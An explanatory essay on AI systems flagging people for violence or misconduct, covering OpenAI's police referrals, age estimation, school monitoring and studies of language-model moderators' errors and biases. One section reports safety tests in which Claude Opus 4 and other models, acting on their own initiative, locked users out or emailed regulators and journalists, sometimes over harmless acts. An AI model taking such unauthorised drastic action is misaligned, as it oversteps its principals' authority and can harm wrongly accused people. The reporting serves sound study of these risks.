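Before the criteria changed, OpenAI typically reported 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Some employees had pushed the company to contact the authorities more often, while its legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. The article's reporter, Georgia Wells, also found that ChatGPT gave advice on weapons and role-played mass shootings, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*.

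On October 30 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times as many as before. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not count the same things. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a specific victim or how many led to an arrest.

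OpenAI publishes counts of the requests governments make to it. It reports receiving 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The same page gives the number of child-abuse reports OpenAI made, but not the number of users it reported for violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of bans or referrals by country. Even those numbers would not show how often OpenAI was wrong. To measure that, it would need to learn from the police how many of the people it reported turned out to pose no threat.

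Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI comes from people who think it did too little. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits, and chief executive Sam Altman has publicly apologised, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports that Florida's attorney general sued the company in June after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek help. A group of states is also investigating possible harm to users and has subpoenaed the company, according to Fortune (2026).

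Chatbot companies had no clear legal duty to report planned violence when the Journal's article appeared, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). Psychotherapists sometimes do have a duty to act. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A court might apply similar reasoning to a chatbot company, although a therapist knows the patient and sees far fewer people.

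### Two people whom OpenAI reported

In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Police went to check on the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her.

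He pleaded guilty in August to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation under a deal that left him without a felony conviction. The screenshots gave the police evidence from outside the chatbot, which mattered because some of what he told ChatGPT may have been untrue. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. The report also dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March. If that's right, his deadline had passed weeks before the local police received the file.

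The second case is still in dispute. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about two months. Police believe he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on June 19, the day before they thought he meant to act, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report.

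The officer in charge said that when police arrived, they confirmed everything the company had reported. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied into a noose. The noose suggests that the man was at risk of suicide, but it's much weaker evidence that he planned to kill his son. The man's lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting his son. By late September prosecutors had not charged him, though the investigation was continuing.

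A man whom OpenAI reported was later released because of delays in the investigation, according to Demirel (2026) in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, so his release doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to report him. OpenAI cites his case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots, but doing so is premature.

In both cases investigators reportedly received what the man had typed but not what ChatGPT had answered. That is a serious omission because ChatGPT's side can change what a message means. If ChatGPT asks for the next scene of a thriller and the user replies, "I'll wait for her in the car park with the gun," the reply looks like a plan without the question. ChatGPT's answers could also make a user look worse, if they showed that it had tried to calm him and he had persisted. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*,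 reports that Brazilian experts questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. OpenAI's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation, so there is little reason to give the police less context.

### The pressure to report more

The lack of a confirmed wrongful referral by OpenAI is only weak evidence that it has made none. A company's failure to report a future attacker may become widely known, but a harmless person whom the police visit may not learn that a chatbot company reported them, and has good reason not to tell a newspaper about being suspected of planning a murder. The public knows about the two fathers whom Google wrongly reported largely because they told their stories to a reporter.

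ChatGPT has so many users that even rare errors add up. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. If its automated tools wrongly escalated a hypothetical one in 100,000 of them each week, staff would receive 12,000 wrong escalations. Dismissing them at ten minutes each would take 50 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

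OpenAI's two hundred referrals to the police in a quarter come to about 15 a week, or one for every 78 million weekly users. Even if all of them had been mistakes, the company would have reported only a few hundred harmless people. Review or strict criteria must therefore stop nearly all flags before they reach the police. But OpenAI could still have banned many more people by mistake, because bans make up most of its action against violence.

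Futurism reports that some critics fear what happens after a correct flag, because armed police could make things worse for a person in a mental health crisis. It also asks how OpenAI would stop a hoaxer from impersonating someone and typing threats so that police raid the victim's home. The automated tools and the reviewers might assess those messages correctly and still send the police to an innocent person, because the messages don't show who typed them.

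### Adults whom ChatGPT treats as minors

OpenAI also uses AI to estimate users' ages. ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers to anyone it estimates to be under 18, regardless of the birthdate they gave, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). An adult wrongly estimated to be under 18 is not accused of misconduct but is left to prove their age, which OpenAI lets them do with a selfie or an identity document.

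OpenAI has said that the system considers signs such as how long an account has existed and what time of day the person is usually active, so it may not work like a language-model judge. These signs are weak evidence about any one person, since a new user who logs on after school hours could be a pupil or a teacher.

Suppose a billion adults and 100 million minors use ChatGPT, and the system recognises 90% of the minors but misclassifies 1% of the adults as minors. It would apply the protections to 90 million minors and 10 million adults, so nine in ten of the people it treated as minors would be minors. A search for violent attackers with the same error rate would be correct about far fewer of the people it flagged, because attackers are much rarer than minors.

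Being mistaken for a minor would be a nuisance for most adults, but it matters more as OpenAI adds restrictions. The company is working on limiting weapons information for people it predicts are minors, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence, so an adult hunter could lose access to practical advice. An adult who doesn't trust the company with a photo or document as proof of age would have to accept the restrictions. Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults lose protections designed for them. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not promised to publish either error rate.

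### Monitoring pupils' messages

Schools in the United States use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts. One of the best-known suppliers, Gaggle, combines machine learning with human reviewers, though its flags may not come from a large language model. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had flagged a message from a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee to friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that they would "kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested her that morning, and her mother said officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

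A language-model judge that received the whole exchange might well have classed the message as a crude joke, but the school would also have had to want that answer. Tennessee requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, and a school that fears breaking such a law has little reason to excuse a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the incident as a teachable moment. Gaggle supplied the flag and the school decided how to respond, the same division of responsibility that Turnitin relies on.

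The Associated Press also obtained records from a school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district alerts about roughly 1,200 incidents over ten months, and officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. Some of the other non-issues may have been correct detections, because a pupil can write something the software was meant to find and still need no help. Officials may also have missed some pupils who did need help. Even so, since only about a third of the alerts seemed important to officials, treating every alert as a police matter would be indefensible.

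These systems can also protect pupils. An alert about self-harm may reach an adult in time to help. If a counsellor handles the alerts, a false one need lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation, so a school can accept many false positives.

Benefit agencies have been slower to find a use for language models' judgements. None of the benefit schemes that caused the scandals in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and Michigan relied on them. The schemes mostly compared incomes, dates and addresses, which a fixed rule can do more cheaply. A language model would be more useful for reading a claimant's letter or school documents. It could clear wrongly flagged people sooner, but it could also reject thousands of honest explanations that an official might have accepted.

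### Models that report wrongdoing unasked

Some models have tried to report people even though nobody had asked them to judge anyone. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which researchers gave the model access to a computer system, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to take the initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out or emailing journalists and the authorities. In one test it played an assistant at a drug company, found apparent evidence of falsified trial data and wrote to US regulators.

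Ordinary users were unlikely to encounter such reporting, because the tests gave the model unusual freedom to act. But Anthropic warned that the model could make mistaken reports if someone gave it incomplete or misleading information. For example, if an employee showed it only half of a company's accounts, a legitimate payment might look like a bribe.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, and used it on models from several companies. Some of the models tried to report a company even when what it had done was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which is close to a pure false positive. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following a familiar kind of story instead of considering whether anyone would be hurt. A human reviewer who checked only whether a case resembled a cover-up could make the same mistake.

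The companies' written rules now discourage this behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once other options have run out. But for now it asks Claude to basically rule out doing so without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue. A 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, told them not to act as enforcers of law or morality and gave whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI released an updated version on October 29, 2026, according to *Safety*, its list of announcements.

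A model that follows the rules may leave a real crime unreported. The rules cover only what a model does on its own initiative, so a company can still run a separate model over the same conversation and send the result to its staff, who may call the police.

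## How reliable are language models as judges of conduct?

In clear cases, language models recognise rude or threatening posts about as well as human moderators. They make many more mistakes on innocent posts that resemble forbidden ones. The reasons they give for a verdict often don't show what produced it.

### False positive rates

A language-model judge's false positive rate varies. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. Several language models then judged the same posts with the full rules in their instructions. The table gives the share of acceptable posts that each of two models flagged, calculated from the precision and detection rates in the paper.

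| 1,000 posts of each kind | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Acceptable posts flagged by Gemini 3.5 | Acceptable posts flagged by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From verified organisations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Similar to posts that Bluesky had labelled | 34.6% | About 12% | About 18% |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | About 68% | About 75% |

A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, depending on which posts it used for the test. On the random posts, 55% of Gemini 3.5's flags and 31% of GPT-5.6's were correct. Many of Bluesky's labels only mark adult images, so a wrong flag may do the author little harm. But if 1 user in 10,000 were planning violence, and a platform used a model with Gemini 3.5's error rates on random posts to find them, fewer than 1 in 200 of the model's flags would be correct.

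*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 3,300 Bluesky posts. Of the posts that Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers all considered acceptable, the models wrongly called 4% to 9% rude, but at most 2% intolerant or threatening. This test left out disputed posts, which made it easier. With those posts included, the models agreed with Bluesky about rudeness 84% to 91% of the time, while the human judges agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time.

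Agreement was lower on Reddit. *The Gray Area* (2026) compared several models' judgments with the final decisions of Reddit's moderators and found only modest agreement, even on cases the moderators had not disputed. This may be because each Reddit community has customs that its written rules leave out.

All these tests compare a model's verdict with people's opinions of a text. They can show whether a post reads as a threat, but not whether its author meant to carry it out, which is what OpenAI's reviewers have to decide about ChatGPT users.

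An operator may also fail to notice that its model flags too much. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that read British police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. It was reliable when it ruled a case out, but it found vulnerability too often. The researchers could not detect this from the output alone and discovered it only by having people check a large, carefully chosen sample. Wrongly classing someone as vulnerable doesn't accuse them of anything, but a model looking for wrongdoing could be oversensitive in the same way.

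The evidence on fraud is thinner. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the research, calls the evidence uneven and finds that most studies use language models to support existing fraud checks rather than replace them.

### Missing context

An early test used doorbell cameras. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed three models frames from 928 Amazon Ring videos and asked whether to call the police. Paid annotators had found a theft or break-in in about 39% of the videos. In the rest, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 11.9% of the time, Gemini 1.0 38.5% and Claude 3 Sonnet 43.0%. (GPT-4's figure leaves out the many occasions when it refused to answer.)

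In one video, a person waited at a door and looked through some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening. When asked about calling the police, it described the same person as "suspiciously lingering" and recommended a call. It had no information about whether the resident was expecting a visitor.

In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude recommended calling the police for about 45% of the videos that showed a crime and about the same share of those that didn't. Like a Robodebt flag, a recommendation to call the police in these neighbourhoods was not evidence that the person at the door had done anything wrong.

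Newer models may make the opposite error and miss misconduct. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* that models tend to classify surveillance footage as normal and often miss crimes. They improved detection by deliberately biasing the model's reasoning towards crime. An operator that added too much of this bias could bring back the false positives of 2024.

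A language model can misjudge conduct because the record it is given is wrong. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested systems that turn police body-camera footage into a list of events and a transcript. On 27 British recordings, the best system attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and the footage did not support 13.6% of the events it listed. Even a model that reasoned perfectly from such a transcript could blame a member of the public for something an officer said. The system might do better on routine footage, since most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents.

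### Jokes, quotations and role-play

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave models one narrow rule at a time. One rule banned offensive wording but exempted mild, joking or quoted words. On a large sample of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that broke this rule but classified only 63% of the whole sample correctly, so most of its errors were wrongly flagged comments. GPT-5.2 caught only a third of the comments that broke another rule, which banned hostile intent. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from another model's scores, which largely matched human judgements on a sample but could contain errors.

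If these results carry over to school messages, a model given the whole exchange might still have flagged the Tennessee girl's joke about her friends' teasing.

Language models can also flag a comment because of ordinary words like "you", which people use in insults but also in advice and thanks. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared several models' verdicts on online comments with human labels. Even after the researchers adjusted each model to flag as many comments as people did, innocent comments that used words like "you" at least four times were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those that never used them. Claude Haiku also exaggerated how much discussions escalate, and rewriting only the "you"s in the third person removed two thirds of the exaggeration.

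Giving the models more context did not make their ratings match people's. When the comment that each reply answered was included, the models' ratings showed hostility spreading less from comment to reply, while human ratings showed it spreading more.

Models can also mistake fiction for misconduct. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, including 465 that a human annotator considered harmless. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of the harmless conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 9%. Some models classed one of these conversations, in which the user and the chatbot were acting out a horror story, as physical aggression.

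These rates would be lower for ordinary chats, because Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four other models had already flagged. The test mainly concerned the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's. The model with the lowest false positive rate, 3%, put only 53% of the conversations in the right category overall.

### Changes of wording that flip a verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to judge everyday quarrels, for example whether someone was wrong to say that love between spouses is conditional. The researchers then reworded the stories and counted how many verdicts changed.

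| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| "AITA" (internet shorthand for "am I the asshole") became "Am I at fault" | 21.3% |
| The writer added that most people thought they had overreacted | 11.6% |
| The writer sounded more remorseful | 10.5% |
| The writer added a trivial detail, such as that the conversation took place over breakfast | 6.9% |

The last row shows roughly how unstable the verdicts were to begin with. Expressing remorse changed somewhat more verdicts than that, which is a problem because innocent people apologise too. A student who writes "I feel like I messed up here" may only regret not having saved any drafts.

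A model's judgment can also depend on how a rule is worded, even when the meaning is the same. In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI program tried to collect a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the rule used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". One example doesn't show how often this happens, and this one involved a program's conduct, not a person's.

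Majumdar and colleagues report better results. When they added or removed parts of Bluesky's rules, 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same. This figure overstates the models' stability, because most posts are plainly acceptable and a model will pass them under almost any instructions. Giving the models detailed rules instead of short descriptions roughly halved the share of random posts they flagged.

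### Dialect and group

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) asked models to decide imaginary criminal cases in which the defendant spoke either African American English or standard American English. The models were generally more likely to convict speakers of African American English, and more likely to sentence them to death. The pattern held when the questions were reworded, and smaller models tended to show less prejudice than larger ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model compares two dialects directly, as it might if a school asked which of two pupils had started a fight.

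*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted group use with pride or affection. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all the systems did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding an explanation of the difference between reclaimed and hostile use to the instructions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and recent ones may do better. But the human judges assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group, which a platform often can't know.

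Bias can also take unexpected forms. In the doorbell study, the models were no more likely to recommend calling the police on people with darker skin. After accounting for other factors, however, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in whiter neighbourhoods, although the researchers had not told them where the cameras were. For videos without a crime, the raw rates of these recommendations did not differ significantly between neighbourhoods, so the study doesn't establish that innocent people in minority areas were wrongly flagged more often.

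### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A flagged person who appeals usually argues against the reasons given for the verdict, which helps only if those reasons influenced the verdict. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues in which models based answers on stereotypes but did not mention the stereotypes in their explanations. Chen and colleagues later found that newer reasoning models often fail to mention hints that clearly influenced their answers, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026).

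*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested legal reasoning in seven openly available models. When asked to justify a verdict, the models named the correct statute or precedent in 67% to 100% of cases. The researchers then replaced that statute or precedent with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same and checked whether the verdict changed. The verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on one test of case law and in 43% to 50% on a test about contracts.

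A model can reach a correct verdict without using the rule it cites, for instance because the facts resemble a case it saw in training. An explanation that names the right rule is therefore poor evidence that the model applied it. Someone who shows that the cited rule doesn't apply may find that the model still reaches the same verdict.

Even a true reason for a decision can mislead the person who receives it. Suppose an agency's model rejects a mother's benefit claim, and the only reason given is that a letter from her child's school is missing. She sends the letter, and the model rejects the claim again because her bank statement shows an old address. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines cases like this, where fixing the stated problem changes nothing because other grounds for refusal remain.

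To find out what drove a verdict, an operator can change the disputed fact, run the case again and see whether the model still flags the person. This is better than relying on the model's own explanation. The operator would have to repeat the test several times with slightly different wording, since wording alone can flip a verdict. Nobody can run the same test on a human judge, who would remember the first decision. The EU's highest court suggested something similar when it said that a company might explain how different data would have changed a result.

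### Errors shared between institutions

Suppose a million innocent people each use ten services, and each service wrongly flags 1% of them. If the services' errors are independent, the chance that all ten flag a given person is 0.01^10, so this will happen to practically nobody. If all ten use one model that makes the same errors each time, they will all flag the same 10,000 people.

| Innocent people, out of a million | Independent errors | Identical errors |
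|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one service | About 96,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by all ten | Practically none | 10,000 |

The services produce 100,000 wrong flags whether their errors are independent or identical. With identical errors, about 86,000 fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the remaining 10,000 are flagged by all ten services. Losing one account in ten is a nuisance, but losing every email, bank and shopping account can shut someone out of ordinary life. As with essay detectors, a second flag from the same model adds no evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal version of this argument, known as algorithmic monoculture.

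Real copies of a model don't make exactly the same errors, because their answers vary somewhat from run to run. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.68 between their errors. A standard formula converts a correlation r between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

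n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies were therefore about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. If flags were as strongly correlated as these forecasts, a person wrongly flagged by one service would have a 68% chance of being wrongly flagged by the next, instead of 1%.

Services that buy different models avoid some of this. In the doorbell study, pairs of models gave different kinds of answer on 30% to 77% of the videos. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked nine model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether AI programs had cheated on coding tasks, and the judges disagreed on 16% to 57% of the tasks. The researchers attributed the disagreement to real ambiguity about what counts as cheating, which universities also face. When models disagree this much, whether a person is flagged can depend on which model the operator bought.

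But models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. Every model in the study of online comments was more likely to wrongly flag people who often wrote "you", and every system that Chance and Chang tested did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Several services could wrongly flag someone who writes in one of these ways, even if each service uses a different supplier.

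In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) points out that separately trained models often agree strikingly, but that whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent judges. Two models may agree because both correctly recognise an obvious death threat. For people wrongly flagged by one model, the useful measure is how often a second model clears them, but most studies of agreement don't report it.

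### Language models as appeal reviewers

Language models have advantages in appeals. Many wrongly flagged people lose because nobody reads their evidence, and a model can read fifty pages of drafts or bank statements in seconds. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) notes that a model can also explain a decision in plain language, let the user reply with context and summarise the dispute for a human reviewer. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 each time they had a frontier model judge all 4,000 posts, or at most about 1.6 cents a post. An appeal would involve more reading, but at such prices an operator could afford to review every flag, including those nobody appeals.

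A model can also be more consistent than a group of caseworkers. When Jain and colleagues showed a model the same video three times, its answers differed for fewer than 10% of the videos. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that using one or a few AI systems for official decisions would let the government test and correct them more rigorously than it can test thousands of officials. That is a good argument, but relying on one system would also expose every claimant in the country to the same errors.

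Models may resist pressure better than people do. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), models and ordinary people advised investors about fraudulent offers. At first, the people endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds and the models endorsed none. When investors pushed for approval, the people held back warnings two to four times as often as the models did. These figures concern missed frauds, not false accusations, but a model that resists an eager investor might also resist a manager who wants more flags.

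Tests of models on actual appeals are few and small. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) used 27 real appeals from an online shopping company, of which 19 had succeeded. The successful appeals took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others. A model that only read the appeal letter would have skipped most of those steps. To judge these appeals properly, it would need access to the company's records, or at least a person to retrieve them.

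A model may also be too easily persuaded. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) gave model reviewers a list of criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a customer's request. The reviewers could be more favourable to an unverified claim if the customer sent it in a separate message than if the customer included it in the original request. A dishonest customer who sends a second message might therefore do better than an honest one who explained everything at the start.

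The Bluesky data allow a rough estimate of how much a second review by a model would help. The researchers thought about 163 of the 1,000 posts Bluesky had labelled were acceptable. Gemini 3.5 would have cleared about a third of these and GPT-5.6 about a quarter, and each would have wrongly cleared only 2% or 3% of the unsafe posts. Review by Gemini would have raised the share of correct labels from 84% to 88%. However, Bluesky may have been right about some of the 163, and neither model was given an explanation from the post's author, which a real appeal would include.
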